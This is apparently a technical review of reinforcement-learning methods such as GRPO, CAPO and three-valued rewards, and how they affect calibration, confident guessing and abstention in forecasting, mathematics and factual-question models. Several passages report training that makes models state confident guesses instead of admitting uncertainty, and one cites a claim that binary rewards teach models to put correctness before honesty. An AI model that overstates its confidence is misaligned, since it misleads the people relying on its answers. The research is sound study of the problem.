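| ReMax | 0.197 | 0.190 to 0.204 |
| DPO | 0.205 | 0.197 to 0.213 |
| Mean-centred GRPO | 0.206 | 0.199 to 0.213 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.210 | 0.200 to 0.220 |
| None | 0.214 | 0.207 to 0.221 |

The two GRPO runs differ by only 0.004, and their intervals overlap. In the same version, ReMax had the lowest ECE at 0.051, and mean-centred GRPO was next at about 0.097. Standard GRPO, DPO and the untrained model were all less well calibrated. So the division made calibration worse here too, but much less than in the gene experiment.

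The Brier score penalizes moderate exaggeration only slightly, so two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in how certain they sound. For example, reporting 95% for an event with an 80% chance adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected score. If roughly a third of a model's forecasts were exaggerated to that extent, its average score would rise by only about 0.007.

Malformed answers also make the comparison less clear. The mean-centred model sometimes switched between Chinese and English or produced broken sentences, and the team scored any answer without a readable probability as 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. If such answers were common in that run, they would have hidden part of the benefit of leaving out the division. When the team scaled up to 110,000 questions, it added penalties for gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations. The published version also simulated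 betting on Polymarket, but did not include standard GRPO in that test. The scaled-up mean-centred model and a combination of seven ReMax forecasts made similar profits, $54 and $52, on stakes of roughly $430.

DPO scored close to mean-centred GRPO but was less well calibrated. It also used different data handling and four passes, so the result is weak evidence about which of these differences was responsible.

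### Agents that look for their own evidence

Ye and colleagues ran the largest of the three comparisons. They used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, as an agent that searched an archive of dated news articles, read some of them, optionally ran calculations, and then gave a probability for each possible outcome. The training questions came from 1,028 Polymarket events, most with more than two outcomes. The test set had 230 later events, each forecast on several dates. Each model made four attempts at every combination of event and date, for a total of 3,188 forecasts.

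The team trained four models, one with the division and one without it for each of two rewards, Brier and log. Within each pair, everything else was the same, including the group size of sixteen responses. The table gives the results after 39 training steps. The Brier score here is a sum over all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2. Forecasts without a usable set of probabilities are invalid and score 2.

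| Training | Invalid forecasts | Brier score, all forecasts | Log score, all forecasts | Brier score, valid forecasts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, with division | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 | 0.714 |
| Brier reward, without | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 | 0.672 |
| Log reward, with division | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 | 0.775 |
| Log reward, without | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 | 0.682 |

The last column is calculated from the first two by removing the invalid forecasts, which count for 2 points each. This shrinks the gap in the Brier-reward pair from 0.090 to 0.042, so more than half of the raw gap came from answers the scorer could not use rather than from bad probabilities. In the log-reward pair, the gap is 0.09 either way, which makes that pair the cleaner evidence. It also suggests that the division does not reliably cause invalid answers, since the model trained with the division had slightly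 fewer of them.

On the same test set, the untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771. Under the log reward, 39 steps of training with the division made the model's score worse than the untrained model's and slightly worse than uniform guessing.

To deal with the invalid answers, Ye and colleagues paired the two models' forecasts by question, date and attempt, and kept a pair only if both forecasts were valid. This left 3,064 pairs under the Brier reward and 3,165 under the log reward. With either reward, the model trained without the division had significantly better Brier and log scores on these pairs, and the gap grew during training. The share of forecasts whose top outcome was correct did not differ significantly between the models (p = 0.099 and p = 0.114).

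To find out what had gone wrong with the probabilities, the team split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the reported probability and the observed frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

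Suppose 100 events fall into two equal sets, and 70% of the events happen in one set and 30% in the other. A forecaster who reports 70% and 30% has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.25, for a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster sorts the events the same way but reports 95% and 5%. Both have a resolution of 0.04 and an accuracy of 70%, but the second forecaster's reliability is 0.0625, which raises the Brier score to 0.2725.

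Ye and colleagues found this second pattern in the models trained with the division. Their forecasts worsened mostly in reliability and little in resolution. Those models put more probability on their top outcome, and the probabilities they reported had lower entropy (measured over the written forecast, not over tokens). They still rated similar outcomes as likely, but overstated the probabilities.

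These agents ran their own searches, so the experiment also includes groups whose responses rest on different evidence, a case the team's proof doesn't cover. The confidence intervals account for variation between events but not between training runs, and each arm appears to be a single run. The results agree across the two rewards, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Better calibration after training with GRPO

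*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that calibration improved during training with GRPO, the opposite of what we would expect if standard GRPO ruined calibration. The system writes 500 questions a day about events due to resolve the next day, lets an agent search the web and forecast, and updates the model once the outcomes are known. Han, Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with a negative Brier reward and four responses per question. Over eight days, ECE fell gradually, and accuracy and Brier scores improved.

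It is unclear whether they kept the division. The paper cites Shao and colleagues' original GRPO and mentions no change to the advantage, which suggests that they did. There was no run without it, so the experiment compares training with no training. Even if the division was in place, there are several ways in which ECE could have fallen:

- Accuracy rose. For a model that reports nothing but 1% and 99%, ECE is 0.99 minus accuracy, so each point of accuracy gained takes a point off ECE without any change in how confident the model sounds.
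- Many of the events may have been close to certain. One of the questions asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. For an event with a true chance of 3%, a push towards 1% does little harm.
- The agents could look up prediction markets, which the authors acknowledge as a possible advantage. Learning to find a market price and copy it would improve calibration under almost any algorithm.
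- Training was short. On average 36% of questions had no retrievable answer when the system checked, and it discarded those, which leaves about 2,600 questions over the eight days. While a model's reports are still widely spread, the theory allows standard GRPO to improve them.

None of this evidence is as strong as an experiment. A second run on the same questions without the division would show how much the division reduced the models' calibration, if at all.

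### Is the single noisy outcome to blame?

A trainer can see whether an event happened but not its true probability. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, blame this for poor calibration. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding the model by the actual outcome failed, which they attribute to the noise in a single outcome and to updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning.

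Their remedy was to replace the outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position, and to stop the updates from acting on the reasoning. They did the latter either by having the model forecast directly or by masking the gradient on the reasoning tokens. With direct forecasts, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

Noise alone can't be the general explanation. Bereket and Leskovec's well-calibrated models also learned from one outcome per question, as did the models Turtel and colleagues trained to compare five scoring rules. Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 7,000 news questions without the division, and all five rules lowered its ECE from the untrained model's 0.110. With mean-centring, the noise in the outcomes averages out over many questions. The noise still slows learning, and training with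 a small model or dataset may not get far enough for it to average out.

The football remedy would also work if the division caused the problem, because the division does no harm once the reward is no longer random. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train on actual game outcomes with and without the division, and treat the reasoning the same way in both runs.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, ran into the same ambiguity. In one experiment, Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for getting close to the answer, and after training it gave the correct answer about 75% of the time. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, tossed a coin weighted accordingly, and scored the model against 0 or 100. This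 version gave the correct answer about 65% of the time. The third was rewarded only for correct formatting and gave the correct answer about 67.5% of the time. The coin-toss version did no better than the formatting-only version, and Levy concluded that the noise was actively harmful.

But Levy trained with standard GRPO, which includes the division. If the correct answer is 60 and the model samples 60 and 70, the division favours 70, because 70 scores better whenever the coin comes up 100. This would also pull the model away from correct answers, so either noise or the division could explain the result.

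Levy's attempt to train on real events with known outcomes is harder to reconcile with the theory. The models used a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles, and they consistently settled on 50% for every question. Standard GRPO should have driven their answers to the extremes. The models may have learned nothing useful about individual questions, which would leave their estimates near 50%, where the division barely pushes answers in either direction. Once a model writes "50%" in every response, training stops changing it. Levy instead attributes the result to outcomes that were too noisy for training at that scale.

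Training on market prices went much better. Levy used the current Polymarket prices of 512 heavily traded questions as the correct answers and scored the models by negative cross-entropy, where higher is better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and models of 3 and 7 billion parameters reached similar scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 with the same information. Training still included the division, but the theory predicts no distortion here because a price is a fixed target. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division in the outcome-based experiments and says it weakens their results.

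### What forecasting teams do now

Several teams that train forecasters now leave the division out. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward, groups of eight and "no division by the standard deviation". On questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 0 is forecasting 50% on everything and 100 is perfect foresight. That put it marginally ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

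Mantic reports no run with the division. It found training more stable with the Brier score as the reward than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. According to the post, small groups are enough because two different forecasts of the same event almost always earn different Brier rewards, so the model rarely gets a group of tied rewards, from which it would learn nothing.

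Ye and colleagues note that OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions its developers generated from news articles, also uses GRPO without the division. Its developers described experiments on the choice of reward and on filtering the questions, but not on the division. Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules didn't include a version with the division either. The direct tests by teams training forecasters on news events are the two GRPO runs on Polymarket questions in 2025 and the four GLM-4.5-Air runs in 2026.

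## Right-or-wrong rewards: confidence that stops tracking correctness

The same forecast of rain can earn different rewards depending on the weather, but a given answer to a mathematics problem always earns the same reward from a checker, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The process that drives forecasts to 0% and 100% needs the reward for the same forecast to vary, so it cannot operate on mathematics problems. Models trained on right-or-wrong rewards can still become worse at signalling which of their answers are wrong, even when the trainer does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

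### What the division changes within one prompt

Suppose k of the G responses to a prompt are correct. The mean reward is k/G, so a correct response lies 1 − k/G above the mean and a wrong one lies k/G below it. Averaging the squared distances gives the variance:

σ² = (k/G) × (1 − k/G)² + (1 − k/G) × (k/G)² = k(G − k)/G².

The group's standard deviation is therefore σ = √(k(G − k))/G.

Now let u₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the correct responses and u₋ the average over the wrong ones. Mean-centred GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of (G − k)/G and each wrong one −k/G. Averaged over the group, the update is

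(1/G) × [k × (G − k)/G × u₊ − (G − k) × k/G × u₋] = σ² × (u₊ − u₋).

Standard GRPO divides this by σ, which leaves σ × (u₊ − u₋). Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size when clipping and the drift penalty have no effect. Both algorithms move the model in the same direction, away from its wrong responses and towards its right ones, and differ only in the size of the step.

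For groups of eight, the weights relative to an evenly split group are:

| Correct responses | σ | Weight, standard GRPO | Weight, mean-centred GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same prompt can produce five correct answers in one group and seven in the next, so the division also changes how much each group counts. This caused the trouble with forecasts, because rainy and dry groups pull the model in opposite directions. It does no such harm with right-or-wrong rewards, because every mixed group pulls, on average, in the direction that raises p, the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. This follows because u₊ averages ∇p/p and u₋ averages −∇p/(1 − p), whatever k is. Without the division, the average update is exactly (G − 1)/G × ∇p, as *Prompts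 Live on an Arc* (2026) derives.

### Which problems get the weight

The weights matter when a training step adds up the updates from many prompts. In a very large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update under standard GRPO approaches ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) concluded in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that standard GRPO effectively maximizes this function of the success rate, whereas RLOO maximizes the success rate itself. Statisticians use the same function to make sampling noise depend less on p.

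The arcsine objective gives the most weight to progress on problems whose success rate is near 0% or 100%. Raising a problem's success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.020 to the objective, while raising it from 95% to 96%, or from 4% to 5%, adds 0.048. Liu and colleagues objected to this difficulty bias when they introduced Dr. GRPO.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect from the solve rates in Big-Math. With very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, the shift is smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0% in their simulated training run.

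The bias can also help. In that simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own adjustable success rate, so learning one could not affect another.

In real language models, the division seems to make little difference to accuracy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares the two versions on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model solved 23.4% of problems at the first attempt with the division and 23.5% without it. Given 128 attempts per problem, it solved 53.4% either way. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that Dr. GRPO scored 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points higher than a standard run in two runs of a model with about a billion parameters. These differences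 were no larger than the spread between random seeds.

Both objectives are highest when the model always answers correctly, and neither rewards it for being unsure when it is about to be wrong.

### Why unanimous groups teach nothing

When a group is unanimous, with answers all right or all wrong, every answer gets an advantage of zero. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, that is 66% with groups of eight. Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous, but according to Bay and Yearick, 17% of groups on Big-Math would still be unanimous with 64 responses each. About 11% of the problems would provide no training signal at any group size, because the model whose attempts were recorded had solved them in all of its 64 attempts or in none.

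Groups in which every response is wrong matter most for confidence. Suppose the model confidently gives the same wrong answer eight times. It most needs to become less sure of errors like these, but training on the group does nothing to discourage them. If the model had said in one response that it was guessing, that response would still have received a reward of zero, like the others. A reward that also scores stated confidence, such as RLCR's, would score that response higher.

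*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such groups to improve accuracy. A second model reads one of the failed attempts and writes a hint, and the first model tries again with the hint in its prompt. If some of the new attempts succeed, the group provides a training signal. The second model is rewarded for hints that produce mixed groups, but less so if the successful solutions would be unlikely without the hint. This can teach the first model to solve the problem, but the reward for its answers still doesn't depend on its confidence.

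Looking only at mixed groups also distorts how difficult a problem appears. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, mixed groups of eight contain 15% correct answers on average, so correct answers look less rare than they are. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that correct answers get too little credit on hard problems and too much on easy enough ones, and that the division rescales this bias without removing it. This claim applies only to mixed groups. If unanimous groups are included as zeros, the average mean-centred update has the right size again, up to the usual constant.

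### Confidence falls behind accuracy without the division

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, give the clearest evidence that calibration can get worse without the division. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on 20,000 mathematics problems, using groups of eight and a right-or-wrong reward. Their GRPO baseline left out both the division and the penalty for drifting away from the original model, because earlier studies had advised against them. During training, accuracy on the test problems kept rising while relative calibration kept falling. Relative calibration also fell with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that treats each response as a whole instead of token by token.

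They measured confidence by perplexity, exp(−f), where f is the average log probability of a response's tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. They computed the AUC for each problem and then averaged the results. A high AUC means that, within a problem, the model usually gives its right answers a higher probability per token than its wrong ones. It doesn't show whether the model recognizes hard problems or says "I'm not sure" when it should. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

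Their Theorem 3 offers an explanation. It starts by rewriting the mean-centred update as a sum over pairs of responses:

Σᵢ (rᵢ − m) × ∇fᵢ = (1/G) × Σ over pairs (rᵢ − rⱼ) × (∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ).

Pairs with equal rewards drop out. Each remaining pair has one right and one wrong response, and contributes the gradient of the gap in f between them. So each training step tries to widen the average confidence gap between right and wrong responses. This sounds like exactly what calibration needs, but the AUC counts how many gaps are positive and ignores how wide they are. Take two right responses, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D:

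| | f of A (right) | f of B (right) | f of C (wrong) | f of D (wrong) | Average gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| After | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.05 | −3.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |

The average gap has tripled because D has become very unlikely, but the model is now more confident in the wrong answer C than in either right answer.

### What the theorem proves

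Counting correctly ordered pairs gives no useful gradient, so researchers who want a high AUC train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also maximizes the AUC. GRPO minimizes the loss φ(t) = −t, where t is the gap in f between a right and a wrong response. Wang and colleagues show that this loss is inconsistent by multiplying every f by a constant greater than 1. The average gap grows by the same factor but the order of the responses doesn't change, so the loss can fall without limit while the AUC stays the same.

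This proves that training with GRPO does not guarantee a better AUC, but not that the AUC must fall. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that reward-only advantages "inevitably" misalign the gradient with calibration.

The link between the proof and actual training is also loose. A language model cannot multiply all its log probabilities by a constant, because its probabilities must add up to 1. And the match between the two gradients holds only for responses drawn from the current model. Once D has become very unlikely, it stops turning up in groups, so training never pushes one fixed loss to its limit. (The paper also cites a general condition for consistency that φ(t) = −t happens to satisfy, so that condition must be missing a requirement, such as a lower bound on the loss.)

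The theorem applies to both versions of GRPO. Dividing by σ multiplies a whole group's update by one number, so the loss is still proportional to the gap.

The theorem therefore does not rule out other explanations for the fall in AUC. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy examples, which lowers the perplexity of both right and wrong responses. But this lowers the AUC only if it changes the order of the responses. Selection may also contribute, because training gradually removes wrong answers, and those that remain may be the ones the model was most sure of, which are the hardest to tell from right ones.

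### Letting confidence into the advantage

Wang and colleagues' own method, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), replaces the loss −t with

log(1 + exp(−t/τ)),

where τ is 0.6 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. This logistic loss is never negative, and it is at least ln 2, or 0.69, for any pair in the wrong order. The share of misordered pairs therefore cannot exceed the average loss divided by ln 2, so a loss close to zero forces the AUC close to 1.

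The gradient of the new loss gives each response a new advantage. A right response earns 1/(1 + exp(t/τ)) for every wrong response in its group, and a wrong response loses the same amount for every right one. With τ = 0.5, the four responses from the "before" row above get:

| Response | f | Mean-centred GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | −0.10 | +0.50 | +0.54 |
| B (right) | −0.40 | +0.50 | +0.78 |
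| C (wrong) | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| D (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

CAPO penalises the fairly confident error C two and a half times as heavily as the hesitant error D, and it favours the hesitant right answer B over A. The checker still returns only 1 or 0. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong still provide no training signal, because they contain no pair to compare.

CAPO also masks out some responses based on their perplexity under the original model. It drops right answers with a perplexity above 2.5 as probable lucky guesses, and wrong answers with a perplexity below 1.05 on the theory that they contain mostly sound reasoning with a small slip. A drawback of the second rule is that it leaves unpenalized some of the errors that the original model was most confident about. But without this masking, token entropy rose slowly and accuracy stalled or declined. Adding the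 masking alone to GRPO did not improve the AUC, so the gain in calibration depends on the new advantage.

| | GRPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on AIME 2025, 1.5B model | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| AUC on AIME 2025, 7B model | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of weighted vote on AIME 2024 and 2025, 1.5B model | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy of weighted vote on AIME 2024 and 2025, 7B model | 33.3% | 38.3% |

For the weighted vote, the model answers each problem 16 times, and each response counts in proportion to its average token probability. The two competitions have 60 problems in total, so a gain of five percentage points is about three problems. The evidence for the improvement in AUC is stronger, because it appeared on all six mathematics benchmarks, with CAPO's accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's. When each model could decline to answer below a confidence threshold, CAPO's answers were right more often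 than GRPO's for the same share of problems answered. Three earlier methods for fixing GRPO's overconfidence did less well, and one of them, SimKO, lowered accuracy by about 12 points on one benchmark.

### Does the division make it worse?

Wang and colleagues' baseline did not include the division, so the division cannot have caused the decline, and subtracting the group mean does not change the direction of the average update. The most likely cause is the reward, which is the same for a confident error as for a hesitant one. Mean-centring does not correct this, so the advantages ignore confidence too. CAPO's success supports this explanation, because calibration improved once the advantages took confidence into account. A reward that ignores confidence therefore seems to be enough to make relative calibration deteriorate. Such a reward does not require certainty, though, since a model that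 spreads its probability over many correct solutions gets the same reward as one that always writes the same solution.

It is unknown whether the division adds to the damage. No study appears to have trained a model on right-or-wrong rewards with and without the division, kept everything else the same, and measured calibration. Wang and colleagues trained only without the division, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which introduced RLCR, also describes training without it.

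*C²GSPG* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its baselines include a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics with standard GRPO, and the same model trained with Group Policy Gradient (GPG), which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The paper calculates confidence from token probabilities, corrected for length.

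| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 0.555 | 0.575 |
| Standard GRPO | 42.8% | 0.491 | 0.501 |
| GPG (no division) | 43.0% | 0.489 | 0.498 |

The two trained models differ by far less than the variation between trials of about 0.01, which suggests a small effect at most. But GPG also has no clipping, handles response length differently and, in this experiment, had no drift penalty. Any of these could have hidden a difference.

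The same comparison on logic puzzles shows a large gap in ECE, with 0.497 for standard GRPO and 0.363 for GPG. GPG also solved more of the puzzles, 53% against 38% for GRPO. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, both models had a mean confidence of 0.88 to 0.89, and nearly all of the gap in ECE comes from the difference in accuracy. GPG's ECE also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.24. In addition, the puzzle rewards took four values instead of two.

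The same arithmetic explains how ECE could improve on the mathematics problems. With either algorithm, the implied mean confidence rose only from 0.92 to 0.93 after training, while accuracy rose by more than eight points.

Other studies of training on correctness differ on how much confidence changes. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO raised accuracy while confidence stayed clustered near 1. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, standard GRPO raised mean confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Confidence before training may explain part of the difference, since a model that is already almost certain has little room to become more so.

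How well confidence tracks correctness also depends on how confidence is measured. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures it by how much a model's sampled answers agree. On that measure, a Llama model trained with a correctness-only reward had an AUC of 0.81. This is well above the values Wang and colleagues found for GRPO with perplexity on AIME 2025, but below the paper's result when training also rewarded calibration.

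*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* reports one controlled comparison in which leaving out the division raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06. That model was being trained to express uncertainty as well as to answer questions, so the result does not carry over to training with a plain right-or-wrong reward.

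Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast uncertain events and did not test right-or-wrong rewards, but papers on reasoning models often cite them as evidence that training with such rewards causes overconfidence. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, cites them to support the claim that binary rewards teach models to put correctness before honesty.

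## Saying "I don't know": abstention and cautious wording under group scoring

A checker that gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to everything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a mistake. A guess is sometimes right, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading, in training and in benchmarks, rewards models for confident guessing.

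Suppose a grader gives abstentions zero and at least one other response full marks. Even if the model doesn't know which response that is, some response must have a chance of earning full marks, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for indicating uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

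### Refusals under a right-or-wrong reward

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a necessary condition missing. On one such test set, UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training. The researchers used PPO, which neither subtracts a group mean nor divides by the group's standard deviation, so refusals can fall sharply without either step.

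Standard GRPO gives a refusal the same advantage as a wrong answer. If one of eight responses is right, six are wrong and one says "I don't know", the right answer gets an advantage of +2.646 and each of the other seven gets −0.378.

Shi and colleagues brought refusals back by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only a refusal earned 1.

| Model | UMWP refusals, ordinary training | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | MATH-500 accuracy, ordinary training | MATH-500 accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
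|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

The smallest model needed 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. Accuracy fell further on some other tests, by up to ten percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems.

The refusals also carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable ones rose from 1% to 94%. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that had started refusing factual questions indiscriminately would have scored just as well.

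### Putting a price on errors

A trainer can make abstaining worthwhile without labelling any question unanswerable, by paying +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p − c × (1 − p) = (1 + c) × p − c.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c, and abstaining earns zero. If the model's probability of being right is p, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever p is below c/(1 + c). The threshold is 0.5 when c = 1, 0.75 when c = 3, and 0.9 when c = 9. Setting c to zero gives the right-or-wrong reward and lowers the threshold to zero, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. The formula is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on errors in recognition.

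Under standard GRPO, the model may learn a different threshold from the one the trainer chose. Take a group of two in which one response answers and the other abstains. As with two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the answer gets an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. For any positive penalty c, its expected advantage is therefore 2p − 1, which changes sign at p = 0.5.

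With c = 3 and an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the model ought to abstain:

| | Right (chance 0.6) | Wrong (chance 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answering | +1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Advantage of answering, mean-centred GRPO | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Advantage of answering, standard GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

Mean-centred GRPO discourages answering, while standard GRPO encourages it. When both responses in a group answer, their advantages sum to zero, so the group affects which answer the model gives but not whether it gives one.

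### Larger groups restore part of the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes any effect of the penalty's size when a group of eight has one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's advantage is +2.646 if it is right and −2.646 if it is wrong. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, derive the general magnitude, √(G − 1) for a group of size G, and confirm by exact enumeration that it is the same for penalties between 1 and 9.

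Normalization preserves the penalty better when right and wrong answers appear in the same group. Suppose four of the eight responses abstain, three are right and one is wrong, with c = 3. The rewards sum to zero and their standard deviation is 1.22, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.82, the wrong one gets −2.45, and each abstention gets 0. The wrong answer's penalty is still three times the size of a right answer's reward, because both are divided by the same standard deviation.

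The learned threshold therefore depends on how many responses in the group attempt an answer. If each answer is independently right with chance p, the threshold in a group of eight is 0.50 with one answer, 0.60 with two, 0.66 with four and 0.67 with six. It should be 0.75 in every case. Larger groups come closer:

| Group size, with half the group answering | Learned threshold (c = 3) |
|---|---|
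| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.74 |

In a large group, the share of right answers is always close to p, so the standard deviation hardly varies from one group to the next. Dividing by it therefore changes the size of the update but not the threshold for abstaining. A large group doesn't stabilize the standard deviation this way for forecasts of a single event, because the whole group shares one outcome.

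Some factual questions behave like forecasts, in that the answers in a group are either all right or all wrong. For example, a model may give the same year every time it answers a question about the date of an obscure treaty. If k of the G responses answer, each of those k gets an advantage of +√((G − k)/k) if the year is right and −√((G − k)/k) if it is wrong, so c again cancels out. If the model cannot tell such questions apart and is right on 60% of them, standard GRPO teaches it to answer them all, however large the group. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *TIAR* that GRPO makes a model's responses to a question increasingly consistent, so this case may become more common as training proceeds.

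Large groups also fail to help when the model rarely answers. Che and colleagues put the cutoff at an answer rate of about 1/G, where G is the group size. Below that rate, most groups contain at most one answer. When the model's chance of answering correctly is between 0.5 and the intended threshold, groups with a single answer push it to answer more often, and groups with many answers push it to answer less often. The answer rate settles where these two effects balance, which depends on the group size rather than the penalty.

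The test of this prediction used a small adjustable switch between answering and abstaining, which took its input from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the threshold answer rate between regimes by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. In the sparse regime, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all produced the same push. The language model stayed frozen, so the result confirms the arithmetic on real questions but does not show how far the threshold moves when a whole model is trained.

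Mean-centred GRPO has neither problem. If the model answers with probability a, the expected push towards answering is

a × (1 − a) × (G − 1)/G × [(1 + c) × p − c],

and only the bracket, which is the expected reward for answering, can change sign.

### Three-valued rewards on real models

The best-known experiment with such a reward is *TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025). They used standard GRPO, including division by the group's standard deviation, with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. For comparison, they also trained with a reward of −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The abstention rates are 100% minus the rates of right and wrong answers.

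| Setting and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved documents, no training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| From memory, no training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| From memory, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

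The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost no abstentions. The three-valued reward cut errors by well over half compared with the untrained model. It also raised accuracy when documents were available, so the drop in errors there did not come only from abstaining more. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained on the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward was wrong almost every time.

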